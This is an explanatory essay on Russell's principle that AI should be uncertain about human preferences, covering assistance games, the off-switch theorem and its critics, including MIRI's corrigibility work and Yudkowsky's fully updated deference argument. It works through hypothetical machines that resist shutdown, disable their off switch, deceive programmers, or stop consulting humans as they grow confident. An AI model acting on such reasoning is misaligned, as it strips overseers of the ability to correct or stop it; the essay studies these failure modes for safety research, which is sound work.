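# Russell's principle that AI should be uncertain about human preferences, and its critics

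## Russell's three principles and the assistance game

Stuart Russell is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and the lead author of a widely used textbook on artificial intelligence. In *Human Compatible* (2019) he argued that his field had the wrong definition of success. AI researchers give a machine an objective and judge its intelligence by how well it achieves that objective. Russell proposed that machines should aim only to satisfy human preferences, and should start out without knowing what those preferences are. He expects such machines to ask questions, take correction and let people switch them off. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which he has led at Berkeley since 2016, has formalized much of this mathematically.

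Some of the most persistent criticism comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to keep very capable AI from causing a catastrophe. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded it in 2000 under another name. MIRI's researchers agree with Russell about what goes wrong when a machine has a fixed objective, but they doubt that uncertainty solves the problem.

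### The trouble with a fixed objective

In what Russell calls the "standard model", designers give a machine a fixed objective, which the machine treats as certainly correct. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) points out that other fields use the same model. Statisticians minimise an expected loss, control theorists minimise a cost, and economists maximise utility or welfare. A fixed objective works in chess, where the rules define winning, but elsewhere people leave out things that matter to them. King Midas, for example, wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and forgot to exempt his food. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats an example from Russell's textbook, in which a vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt does best by dumping the same dirt and cleaning it up again.

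Russell's favourite real-world example is social media. In his chapter *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he argues that algorithms built to maximise clicks learn to make their users more predictable, which may feed polarisation. The support he cites is a magazine article he co-wrote, so it is safer to treat the example as an illustration than as a finding.

A bad objective is more dangerous because it can give a machine a reason to stop people from switching it off. As Russell often says, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." Suppose that a robot's only objective is to deliver a coffee, which scores 1, and that there is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off on the way. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected score is 0.9. If disabling the switch lowers the score by 0.02 because of the time and effort involved, the robot can expect 0.98 by disabling it.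 It would therefore disable the switch even without a survival instinct. The same reasoning applies to almost any objective, because a machine that is off achieves very little.

Telling the machine about the mistake does not help either. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) consider a machine that maximises some utility function U (a rule that scores how good each outcome is) and then learns that its programmers had meant a different one, U*. Switching to U* would lead to outcomes that score badly by U, so the machine has a reason to prevent the change, and perhaps to deceive the programmers until it can.

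### The three principles

Russell thinks that the error came from copying a definition of rationality that suits people. Humans are entitled to pursue their own objectives; machines are not, and ought to pursue ours. But our objectives are in us, so a machine that pursues them has to find out what they are. *Human Compatible* condenses this into three principles:

1. "The machine's only objective is to maximize the realization of human preferences." It gets no goals of its own, survival included.
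2. "The machine is initially uncertain about what those preferences are." In an interview on 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, Russell called this less a principle than "a statement of fact", and also the part that brings the safety.
3. "The ultimate source of information about human preferences is human behavior." Nobody has to write the preferences down in advance.

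Unlike Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which are rules built into his fictional robots, Russell's principles are for the people who design machines. They describe the problem a machine should be built to solve, and engineers are not meant to program them in as commands. Russell also thinks that stating this problem well makes some of Asimov's laws redundant. For example, Asimov's third law orders a robot to protect its own existence. A machine built on Russell's principles would keep itself in working order without such a law, but only insofar as that was useful to people.

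Russell uses "preferences" to mean far more than likes and dislikes. In *Human Compatible* they "cover everything you might care about, arbitrarily far into the future", and he later defines them technically as preferences among lotteries over complete futures. A lottery here is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each, so having such preferences means being able to rank whole courses of history, and gambles between them. Russell relies on this breadth when he answers the objection that helpful machines would sap human independence. He replies that people also prefer not to be enfeebled, so a well-designed machine would sometimes refuse to tie their shoelaces. "Behavior" is equally broad and includes choices, commands, requests and permissions, as well as inaction and the artifacts and institutions that people have left behind.

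Russell's principle says that the machine is "initially" uncertain about human preferences. It starts with a prior, meaning the probabilities it gives to rival accounts of those preferences before it has evidence, and revises them as evidence comes in. Russell wants the prior to give some probability, however small, to every logically possible preference, because no amount of evidence can raise a probability that starts at zero. But he does not promise that the uncertainty will last. A machine that learns well will become less uncertain over time, and much of the later dispute is about what happens as it does.

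### The assistance game

The mathematics grew out of inverse reinforcement learning, which Russell introduced in 1998. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a machine learns how to behave from the rewards it receives. In inverse reinforcement learning, it observes behaviour and infers the rewards behind it. According to *Quanta Magazine*, Russell realised around 2014 that a machine unsure of what people value could use a method like this to find out.

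One way to learn human preferences from behaviour is to infer a reward function, then train an AI to maximise it. The retrospective *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* recalls the naive version that people discussed at the time, which would infer the function from a huge record of human behaviour such as the internet. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found two faults in the underlying method. A robot that adopts the human's reward function would try to get coffee for itself when it should get coffee for the human, though this is easy to fix. The harder fault is that the method assumes people behave as though no robot were watching, and people who want help don't behave that way.

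So they put both parties into one game, which they called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) and which researchers now call an assistance game. Its parts are:

- a set of world states, *S*;
- a set of actions for the human and another for the robot;
- a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state from the current state and both actions;
- a set Θ of possible reward parameters, one of which, θ, is the true one, and only the human observes it;
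- a reward function R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), which scores a state and a pair of actions in the light of θ;
- a prior P₀ over the starting state and θ, which both players know;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count.

At each step, both players see the state, choose their actions, observe each other's choice and receive the same reward, which is the human's. In his newsletter summary of the book, Rohin Shah, then a researcher at CHAI, matched the parts of the game to Russell's three principles: the robot's payoff is the human's reward, only the human knows θ, and the robot learns about θ from what the human does.

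Suppose a human, Harriet, and a robot, Robbie, to use Russell's names, are in a kitchen, and Harriet wants coffee most mornings. If she makes it quickly and well while Robbie watches, Robbie learns a little. She does better to go slowly, explain the steps, and show Robbie where she keeps the spare beans, even though she needs none today. This takes an extra minute now but saves her many later. Robbie may ask what the button with the steam symbol does, or make an undrinkable first pot under supervision. Questions take up Harriet's time, which counts in the shared reward, so Robbie should ask only when the answer could change what it does. Teaching and asking both arise without being programmed as rules, because the two players share a reward and one knows something the other needs.

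A toy example from the same paper illustrates this teaching with numbers. A paperclip is worth θ to Harriet and a staple is worth 1 − θ. Robbie initially treats every θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Harriet moves first and makes two items in any mix. Robbie then makes the final move, producing either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so Harriet very slightly prefers staples. If she considers only her own move, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that assumes she chose this way concludes that θ is below 0.5 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she instead makes one of each, her own move is worth only 1.00, but Robbie responds with 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own move and gains 4.1 on Robbie's. In the best pair of strategies, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, roughly 0.45 to 0.55, and Robbie interprets her choice on that basis.

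Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then compared the two styles of demonstration in a grid navigation task with 500 randomly drawn reward settings. The "expert" demonstrator went straight to the best spot and stayed there. The teaching demonstrator visited the good areas, and the robot that learned from it did better on every measure. Because an algorithm played the human in both conditions, we can learn about the structure of the game from this experiment, but little about real teachers. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) found the same pattern in larger games, with the human teaching and the robot interpreting the human's actions as teaching.

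*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), by Shah and several CHAI colleagues, contrasts the assistance game with learning a reward first and optimising it afterwards. They describe a robot that must bake a pie for someone who is busy and cannot yet say which filling she wants. A system with separate stages has to settle the reward before it acts, so it either waits or guesses. In an assistance game, the robot can plan around information it does not have yet, so it can make the dough, which every pie needs, and ask about the filling when she is free.

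All of this describes the best the pair could do if they agreed on their strategies before Harriet learned θ. But no one can program Harriet, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call it "clearly infeasible" to make both players follow a set policy. The game also has only one human, whose preferences don't change. Russell lists conflicts between people and changing preferences among the open problems.

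### When uncertainty changes what the machine does

Uncertainty about human preferences does not by itself make a machine cautious. Suppose that Robbie can take some action or do nothing, that doing nothing is worth 0, and that the action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −4 to Harriet. If Robbie has no way to learn which, it computes ½ × 10 + ½ × (−4) = 3 and acts. It would also act if it were certain of +3, or if it faced even odds of +1,006 and −1,000, because its choice depends only on the average, which is 3 in every case.

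Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a version of this for games in which the robot learns from the human for a while and then works alone. Once it is alone, its best policy is to maximise reward as though θ equalled its mean under the robot's beliefs. Suppose that, in the office-supplies game, Harriet makes two staples whenever θ is below ⅓. Robbie sees two staples and treats all values of θ from 0 to ⅓ as equally likely. From then on it acts as though θ were exactly ⅙, so its remaining uncertainty doesn't affect what it does. It makes 90 staples, for an expected reward of 75.

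Russell accepts the point. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* he writes that uncertainty can be "integrated out" if nothing can resolve it, leaving an equivalent problem with a definite, average objective. He adds that this step is invalid when more evidence about the true objective may arrive. In the example with +10 and −4, if Harriet can tell Robbie which case holds, Robbie acts in the good case and refrains in the bad one, and the expected value rises from 3 to 5. Asking is worthwhile as long as it reduces that value by less than 2. On Russell's account, then, his machines differ from the standard model because they can receive information about people's preferences while they are running. The same reasoning underlies the group's theorem that an uncertain machine has an incentive to let a human switch it off.

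### Corrigible machines and sovereigns

MIRI's researchers start from a different requirement. Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction, and they list four things this requires. The agent must tolerate, and preferably help, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive them. It must tend to repair safety measures such as a shutdown button when they break, or at least report the damage. And it must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or builds other agents.

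By design, nothing in the list depends on the agent having good goals. People use an off switch when they think something has gone wrong, and the fault may lie in the part of the machine that works out what people want. If a machine accepts correction only when its goals are sound, the safeguard fails in the cases it was meant for. Soares and colleagues considered uncertainty about the utility function as a remedy and rejected it for this reason. Their example, which they call overly simplistic, is a machine told to maximise the internal satisfaction of all humans and left to discover what produces it. The programmers assume that if it does something alarming, they can just express their dissatisfaction. The machine instead investigates whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and resists anyone who tries to stop it drugging them. Russell can reasonably reply that his machine aims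 at preferences, and that people's objections to the drugs would be strong evidence about those. MIRI's worry remains, though, because some rule has to turn objections into evidence, and the programmers may have got that rule wrong too.

Corrigibility is also hard to add by hand. Suppose the programmers reward the machine for shutting down when someone presses the button. If continuing its work is worth 10 and shutting down is worth 4, the machine has a reason to stop people from pressing the button. If shutting down is worth 20, it has a reason to get the button pressed, perhaps by doing something frightening. Setting the two values equal removes both incentives in the simplest case, but Soares and colleagues knew of no utility function that met all their conditions. Seven years later, Yudkowsky reported in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* that the institute had tried and failed to find a coherent formula.

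In the same essay, Yudkowsky separates two approaches to building a safe superhuman AI. One is to build a sovereign, an AI that acts on its own judgement of what is good and need not accept correction. This is safe only if the AI wants exactly what people would want on fuller reflection, and Yudkowsky thinks human values are too complicated for anyone to get that right on the first try. The other is to build a corrigible AI, which does not want exactly what we want but still lets us stop it. He thinks this also looks unworkable because resisting shutdown is useful for nearly every goal, though he considers it less unworkable than building a sovereign. He also warns against going back and forth between the two approaches.

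Russell's machine has features of both a sovereign and a corrigible machine. Its only objective is to give people what they want, as a sovereign's would be, but it is also supposed to accept correction. It does so because it believes that Harriet knows something about her preferences that it does not, and that her attempt to switch it off is evidence of what she knows.

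## Why an uncertain machine would accept being switched off

To test whether this reasoning holds up, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduced it to a single decision. Robbie is considering an action that would be worth U to Harriet. Harriet knows U, while Robbie has only a spread of probabilities over what it might be. Robbie moves first and has three options:

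- It can act at once, which yields U.
- It can propose the action and wait. Harriet then either lets it go ahead, which yields U, or switches it off, which yields 0.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.

"Acting at once" covers anything that bypasses human oversight, so booking a restaurant without asking and disabling the off switch count as the same move in this game. That keeps the mathematics simple, but it also means that a robot that "refuses to defer" in the model may be doing something quite harmless.

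### The theorem

Suppose Harriet is rational, so she lets the action go ahead if U is zero or more and switches Robbie off if U is negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is then never worse than the other two options. If Robbie thinks U could be either positive or negative, waiting is strictly better than both.

To see why, compare waiting with acting at once. The two differ only when U is negative, and in those cases Harriet replaces a loss with 0. Now compare waiting with Robbie switching itself off. These differ only when U is positive, and then Harriet lets the gain through. Robbie's incentive to wait, written Δ, is the margin over the better of the two alternatives:

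Δ = min{ P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0] }

Robbie's incentive to defer to the human is the smaller of the expected gain it would forgo by switching itself off and the expected loss it would risk by acting.

The proof works like a standard result about the value of information, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. Someone who maximises expected utility can't expect to do worse by looking at free evidence before choosing. Here the evidence is Harriet's decision, from which Robbie learns whether U is positive or negative.

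The result depends on Robbie being uncertain and on a person with preferences controlling the switch. If lightning triggered the switch half the time, waiting would on average be worth half as much as acting, and Robbie would do better to act or to shut itself down. A robot that is sure of U learns nothing from Harriet. It is indifferent about waiting if she is perfectly rational, and prefers to decide alone if there is any chance she will choose wrongly. The theorem also assumes that Robbie can learn about U only from Harriet's decision, and the paper includes the caveat that other sources of information could undo the result.

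### Booking a hotel

Russell illustrates the theorem in *Human Compatible* with an expensive hotel that Robbie could book for Harriet. Robbie thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to 60. If it books without asking, the expected value is the midpoint, 10. If it asks, there is a 60% chance that Harriet approves, and the booking is then worth 30 on average. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18. The extra 8 comes from the bad bookings she would prevent, which have a probability of 40% and an average value of −20.

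Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through the same choice for a more confident Robbie, which puts the value between −10 and 90. Booking outright is now worth 40, and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. Robbie still has a reason to ask Harriet even though it is 90% sure that she wants the hotel. But the gain from asking has fallen from 8 to 0.5, and a small complication could cancel it.

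### When Harriet makes mistakes

Real people sometimes press the wrong button. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this with a "noisily rational" Harriet, who errs mostly when little is at stake. The probability that she lets an action go ahead is

π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)),

where β measures how error-prone she is. If β is 10, she wrongly allows an action worth −10 about 27% of the time, but one worth −30 only about 5% of the time. If Robbie's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to wait is

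Δ = σ²E[π̇] − |μ|Pr(C).

The first product is the benefit of consulting Harriet. Here σ² measures Robbie's uncertainty, and E[π̇] is the average slope of π, or how much more willing Harriet becomes to allow an action as it gets better for her. If she pressed the switch at random, the slope would be zero and consulting her would bring no benefit.

The second product is the loss. C, for "correction", is the event that Harriet overrides Robbie's best guess, which means switching Robbie off when μ is positive. Robbie would expect to lose |μ| from an override that had nothing to do with U, like the lightning.

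Suppose that β and μ are both 10. If Robbie's standard deviation σ is 20, the benefit is 5.62 and the loss is 3.52, so Δ is 2.10 and Robbie waits. If σ is 10, the benefit is 1.78 and the loss is 3.03, so Δ is −1.25 and Robbie acts without consulting Harriet. Harriet is equally error-prone in both cases and the action has the same expected value, so Robbie stops consulting her only because it is more certain.

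Sometimes we would want a machine not to defer to the person who might switch it off. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what it should do, and a toddler pressing a button is little evidence that anything is wrong, so it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. But the same formula applies to a car that mistakenly thinks a competent adult has a toddler's judgement.

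Uncertainty strengthens a robot's incentive to wait, but too much can make the robot less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a designer who sells a robot to customers with varying preferences, each of whom gives it a noisy hint about what they want. When the designer made the robot treat the hints as less reliable than they were, its incentive to wait grew, but beyond a point it produced less value for the customer. Value peaked when the robot's uncertainty matched the evidence. The loss was steeper when the robot had more actions to choose from. They conclude that an overconfident machine "will be difficult to correct" and an underconfident one "will be ineffective".

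### Obedience over many orders

Robbie makes only one decision in the off-switch game. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives a series of orders. The robot learns from each order what its owner wants, and decides each time whether to obey. The paper proves that the best possible robot obeys every order if and only if the human is perfectly rational. If she sometimes gives the wrong order, a robot that works out her preferences from all her orders so far can do better for her than one that always obeys, but only by sometimes disobeying.

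In their simulations, which gave the robot ten possible actions at each step, the robot obeyed less and less as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were actually best for the human. A more error-prone human eventually gained more from the robot's independence, but the robot took longer to learn from her because her orders were weaker evidence of her preferences.

These results depend on the robot having the right model of what people can care about. When Milli and colleagues left out some of the features that mattered to the human, the robot became less obedient than it should have been, and sometimes did worse than a blindly obedient one. Adding irrelevant features did much less harm. It made the robot more obedient, and the robot still ended up outperforming a blindly obedient one. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to err on the side of a richer model and of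 obedience.

They also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders regardless of its own judgment. For each one, it works out whether it would have obeyed if it had seen no other orders. A robot that adopts whichever preferences best explain its orders should nearly always find that it would have. If it often finds that it would have disobeyed, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. In simulations, the test helped a robot with missing features and did little harm when none were missing.

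### Neth's objections

Neth, a philosopher, doubts that an uncertain machine would reliably defer even in the single-decision game. One objection is that the machine might not choose to learn. Good's theorem applies only to an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs by the rules of probability. Designers might prefer a machine that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, as many people do. Such a machine can rationally turn down free evidence, because evidence is occasionally misleading and the machine gives extra weight to that possibility. Exact updating is also computationally intractable in general, so real machines will approximate it at best. A machine that takes this into account can't be certain that it will handle new evidence correctly, so it will sometimes do better to refuse it.

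This objection removes the guarantee that a machine would accept being switched off, but it doesn't show how often one would refuse. Neth's other objection, which includes numbers, is that Robbie might misread Harriet's answer because the line is noisy, or because she is lying or deceiving herself about what she wants.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, had already shown how to calculate the value of asking for any beliefs and any error rates. It is the expected gain from good actions that Harriet approves, minus the expected loss from bad actions that she approves by mistake. Suppose that yes comes across as no, and no as yes, with probability ε. For Russell's original Robbie, with values from −40 to 60, asking is worth

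0.6 × (1 − ε) × 30 − 0.4 × ε × 20 = 18 − 26ε.

This is more than the 10 from booking outright as long as ε is below 8/26, or about 31%. For the confident Robbie, asking is worth

0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε,

which is more than 40 only if ε is below 0.5/41, or about 1.2%. The threshold is so low because Harriet has little to correct. Her genuine refusals save the confident Robbie 0.5 on average, while a mistaken refusal costs it a booking worth 45.

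This doesn't contradict the theorem about free information, because a robot that defers learns the answer but also gives up the option of ignoring it. Suppose ε is 2% and the confident Robbie hears a no. Robbie then puts the chance that Harriet really wants the hotel at about 16%, which makes booking worth roughly 2.8 on average, so it would rather book anyway. Neth calls it "cold comfort" that Robbie is willing to listen to her when her answer can't change what it does.

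One could reply that Robbie is right to book, since a faint no on a bad line probably is a mistake if Robbie has good grounds for its confidence. Neth grants this for a robot whose prior is reasonable, but points out that the off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from getting such details right, and a prior may be as hard to specify as an objective. The stakes might also be far higher than a hotel bill. Neth uses Russell's example of a machine that is fairly sure people will accept a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange. If the machine also thinks it might misread their answer, it may go ahead without asking.

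The 1.2% figure depends on how errors arise. Neth's error rate, ε, is the same whatever is at stake, which suits a noisy line. Harriet's own errors of judgement may be rarer when a lot is at stake, as in the noisily rational model, and those errors do less to weaken Robbie's incentive to defer. But Neth's main point doesn't depend on the exact figure. For any error rate above zero, Robbie stops deferring at some level of confidence.

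### When each side sees different facts

So far Harriet has known everything relevant to the decision, but an advanced machine might well know things that she doesn't. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), including Russell, gave each player only some of the relevant information. They found that a machine may then avoid asking even a perfectly rational human whose interests it shares.

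In one of their examples, Harriet wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, but Robbie doesn't. Robbie has obtained some code for the job and can tell whether it is legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. Harriet can't. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

| Harriet's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
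|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose Robbie always asks. Harriet refuses on version 1.0, where running code of unknown type is worth −1 on average, and approves on version 2.0, where it is worth +2. Their average payoff is 1. The best plan is for Robbie to run legacy code without asking and ask only about modern code, which Harriet approves on version 2.0 and refuses on 1.0. This raises the average to 7/4. Part of the improvement comes from Harriet being able to infer that the code is modern when Robbie asks.

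The original theorem still holds when Robbie, the robot, knows nothing relevant that Harriet, the human, doesn't, so Robbie can always defer to her without loss. When Harriet knows nothing that Robbie doesn't, Robbie never needs to ask. Between these extremes, obvious remedies such as giving Harriet more information can make Robbie ask less. In a variant with three system versions, Robbie always asks when Harriet knows only the first digit of her version number. Once she knows the full number, the best plan is for Robbie to run one kind of code without asking.

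Communication can likewise make Robbie defer more or less. If Robbie could tell Harriet which code it had, she would approve only the two good combinations, the average would rise to 2, and always deferring would again be optimal. But if Robbie can tell her only a limited amount, letting it say slightly more can make it defer less. Garber and colleagues construct games in which one extra message takes Robbie from always asking to almost never asking.

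Robbie avoids asking only when that serves Harriet better according to her payoffs, but Garber and colleagues argue that this can still be a problem because a payoff function may not capture everything a person cares about. Harriet might, for example, want to keep control of her computer even if some files were deleted as a result. They leave open how often situations like their examples arise in practice.

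### Learning from imperfect people

All these versions assume Robbie's uncertainty, whereas *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) makes it the result of learning. In a signalling game, one player has private information and sends the other a message. Here the message is a list of Harriet's choices between pairs of options, which in the paper's example are risotto recipes with different amounts of butter. Robbie uses her choices to estimate how much she would like each recipe, and then decides whether to make a new one, stick with her usual one, or let her choose.

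If Harriet is rational, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, as in the original theorem. If she makes errors and Robbie is certain of her preferences, it never defers. If Robbie is uncertain, whether it defers depends on how uncertain it is and how prone she is to error. Uncertainty is therefore necessary for deference to imperfect people but doesn't guarantee it.

Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which Robbie learned from 30 noisy choices. A version that kept only its single best estimate of Harriet's tastes never deferred. Three versions that also tracked their uncertainty sometimes deferred, and differed little from one another. The theorem already implied the first result, so the simulations illustrate the theorem more than they test it. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that models with no measure of their own uncertainty "risk disabling their own off-switch".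 This counts every failure to ask as disabling the switch, which is an exaggeration when a robot is adding butter to a risotto.

They also consider what happens when asking takes some of Harriet's time or patience. A Robbie with no uncertainty then never defers, even to a perfectly rational Harriet, while an uncertain Robbie defers only when it expects the benefit to outweigh the burden of asking. In the hotel example, if a question reduced Harriet's payoff by 1 unit, Russell's original Robbie would still ask, but the confident one would book without asking her. Their results on lying are mixed. Because Robbie is trying to maximise Harriet's payoff, honesty is her best policy if her only limitation is that she can't tell similar options apart and she is free to say so. If random errors distort her choices, however, a misleading message can sometimes be her best move in a single round. The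 authors expect this not to hold over repeated rounds, but they leave the proof to future work.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes one way designers can make people look less rational than they are. Someone may find two options incomparable, perhaps because one is kinder and the other more honest. If the system forces her to pick one, she may choose at random and reverse herself the next time. To the machine this looks like error, which weakens its reason to defer to her. People who compare pairs of chatbot answers to produce training data usually face such forced choices. Benavoli and colleagues would let them answer that neither option is better.

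One proposal includes a separate safeguard for shutdown. An instruction to shut down would take absolute priority over the machine's other tasks, so no amount of success at a task could make up for evading it. Such a machine would not need to be uncertain about the value of its work to stop. The proposal acknowledges, however, that a machine would find it hard to learn this priority from data about people's preferences.

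## Yudkowsky's problem of fully updated deference and the replies to it

In the off-switch game, Harriet's decision is Robbie's only source of information about her preferences. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warned in their conclusion that if Robbie had another source, it might have an incentive to disable its off switch, learn what it needed, and then decide whether to act. A capable machine would have many such sources, since it could read what people have written, watch what they do and ask them questions.

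Yudkowsky built a general objection on this possibility in *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital. A machine has "fully updated" once it has learned everything it can about what people want. Yudkowsky argues that it then has no reason left to defer to them, and that it will resist shutdown well before that point.

### The argument step by step

Yudkowsky begins by granting much of what Russell's side needs. In his example, Robbie thinks three utility functions, U₁, U₂ and U₃, are equally likely to be the true one. Scott Alexander retells the argument in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), on his blog Astral Codex Ten, where the three functions are preferences for blue paperclips, red paperclips and yellow staples. Yudkowsky assumes that no single outcome does well under all three, and that people left to themselves would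 do fairly well by whichever function is true, because their behaviour reflects it.

Robbie comes to favour U₁ and starts making blue paperclips, and Harriet runs for the off switch. Robbie takes this as strong evidence against U₁, which leaves U₂ and U₃ at 50% each. Suppose that the true function scores every outcome from 0 to 100, and that red paperclips are worthless if people want yellow staples, and vice versa. Robbie's options might then look like this:

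| What Robbie does | Score if U₂ is true | Score if U₃ is true | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps making blue paperclips | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Makes only red paperclips | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Makes only yellow staples | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Hedges by making half of each | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Lets Harriet switch it off | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Resists, learns which is true, then acts | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Without the last row, Robbie does best by letting Harriet switch it off. This holds even if people are less capable than Robbie, as long as they score above 50. That threshold falls as the number of possible functions grows. With ten equally likely and incompatible functions, hedging would score 10. But the case for deferring requires some variety among the candidate functions. Yudkowsky points out that if the only candidates were paperclips and staples, a universe filled half with each would probably outscore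 anything people would do on their own.

The last row shows his objection. Robbie can avoid shutdown, gather all the evidence it can, and then optimise whatever it has learned. This scores 100, against 60 for deferring. Resisting can be the better choice even if Robbie isn't sure it will identify the right function. If it expects to do so with probability p, and scores 0 when it gets it wrong, resisting has an expected score of 100p, which is higher than 60 whenever p is above 0.6. If Harriet switches it off anyway, the score is 60, the same as for deferring, so Robbie loses nothing by trying unless the attempt itself does damage.

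In this story, Robbie treats Harriet's dash for the switch as information and gives up on blue paperclips, but it carries on. As in Neth's hotel example, Robbie can learn from Harriet without deferring to her.

Robbie also has a reason to resist shutdown before it has learned anything more. If it can foresee that it will one day know enough to do better than people would, shutting down today means losing the chance to do so. Yudkowsky writes T for the utility function that a machine would settle on after seeing all the evidence it could collect, and V for what people really value. If the programmers can predict that their machine will eventually want to pursue T without interference, a sufficiently intelligent machine can predict this too, and a consistent reasoner acts now on conclusions it knows it will reach. The machine would therefore be exactly as corrigible as one with T as its fixed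 objective. If T is far from V, the programmers still have the problem that uncertainty was meant to solve. The machine would even have a reason to stop them from changing the rule by which it learns, because a different rule would lead it to a utility function other than T.

### Making preferences unobservable

Having Robbie believe that it can never find out which function is true might block the last option, but Yudkowsky replies that this would also remove its reason to defer. Robbie defers because it thinks people would act differently depending on whether U₂ or U₃ is true, and in that case it can find out which is true by watching them.

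Suppose instead that people would behave in the same way whichever function was true. Robbie could then learn nothing about the true function from their behaviour, but that behaviour must still be a decent compromise between U₂ and U₃, or Robbie would have no reason to defer to them. A more capable optimiser could probably find a better compromise. If human behaviour had no connection with the true function, Robbie would have no reason to consult anyone, and would act on the average of the remaining possibilities as it would on a fixed objective.

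Yudkowsky still thinks that any solution of this kind needs uncertainty about the utility function, because without it a machine cannot represent the possibility that its programmers got the function wrong. But the approach still lacks a machine that would conclude, from people's attempt to shut it down, that its own reasoning will go wrong even after it has taken the attempt into account. Ordinary decision-makers update on the evidence and trust the result. He offers the puzzle "Death in Damascus" only as a possible direction for research. In it, Death, an excellent predictor, tells you that you will die in whichever of two cities you choose, so any decision gives you evidence that you decided wrongly.

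### Russell and Yudkowsky in 2022

Alexander published his post with comments from Russell and Yudkowsky. He had described Russell's approach as moving the problem up a level, since programmers would no longer have to specify human preferences but would have to specify the rule for learning them, and get that right the first time. Russell answered with an analogy. Someone asked to guess the square root of a trillion-digit number might instead write a square-root algorithm and prove it correct, and nobody would call that merely moving the problem up a level. Yudkowsky agreed that a correct rule for learning preferences is almost certainly much simpler than the preferences themselves, and that finding one would be progress towards an aligned sovereign. But if the rule leads to the wrong utility function, he wrote, "its metaness doesn't help at all on corrigibility", because the machine will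 still act on that function.

Russell and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how the machine would behave while it is still learning. Russell described a machine that starts from a weak prior and converges gradually, and in the meantime acts cautiously, asks permission and observes more. Yudkowsky replied that the machine will stop exploring when it no longer expects to find useful evidence, which may be well before it is certain, and that it can foresee this. The online discussion *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* supports him, pointing out that the amount a machine expects to learn quickly falls towards zero and that its caution falls too.

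Russell's most direct answer was that the extra option begins with an action, "do nothing, keep observing". The off-switch theorem covers any action, so Robbie should propose this one to Harriet too. She might object, perhaps because Robbie is using scarce resources or blocking the train tracks while it observes. Russell saw no problem if observing is absolutely guaranteed to be harmless.

This is a good answer if Robbie has a realistic view of what Harriet might mind. People generally dislike having a machine disable its off switch against their wishes, and a machine that serves their preferences would have to weigh that dislike against disabling the switch. But Robbie itself judges whether observing is harmless. If Harriet has no reason to object under any of its hypotheses about her, it will see no reason to ask her.

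Russell's other main objection was that MIRI's example starts with a bad prior. The AI ends up certain of a very bad utility function, which he said could happen only if its designers gave zero probability to everything except a few colours of paperclip. No one at CHAI proposes that prior. He added that a prior might exclude people's true utility function and still include one very close to it. If maximising that one gave people at least 99.9% of the utility they could have had, it would probably serve them far better than their own unaided efforts.

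Yudkowsky answered that the paperclips stand for a general problem. He expects that any rule people now know how to state would settle far from human values by the time gathering more evidence stopped being worthwhile, and he thinks maximising the result would destroy everything people care about. If somebody did find a correct rule, the machine would be an aligned sovereign, but it still wouldn't be corrigible. If the programmers had left out a line of code, it wouldn't let them add it.

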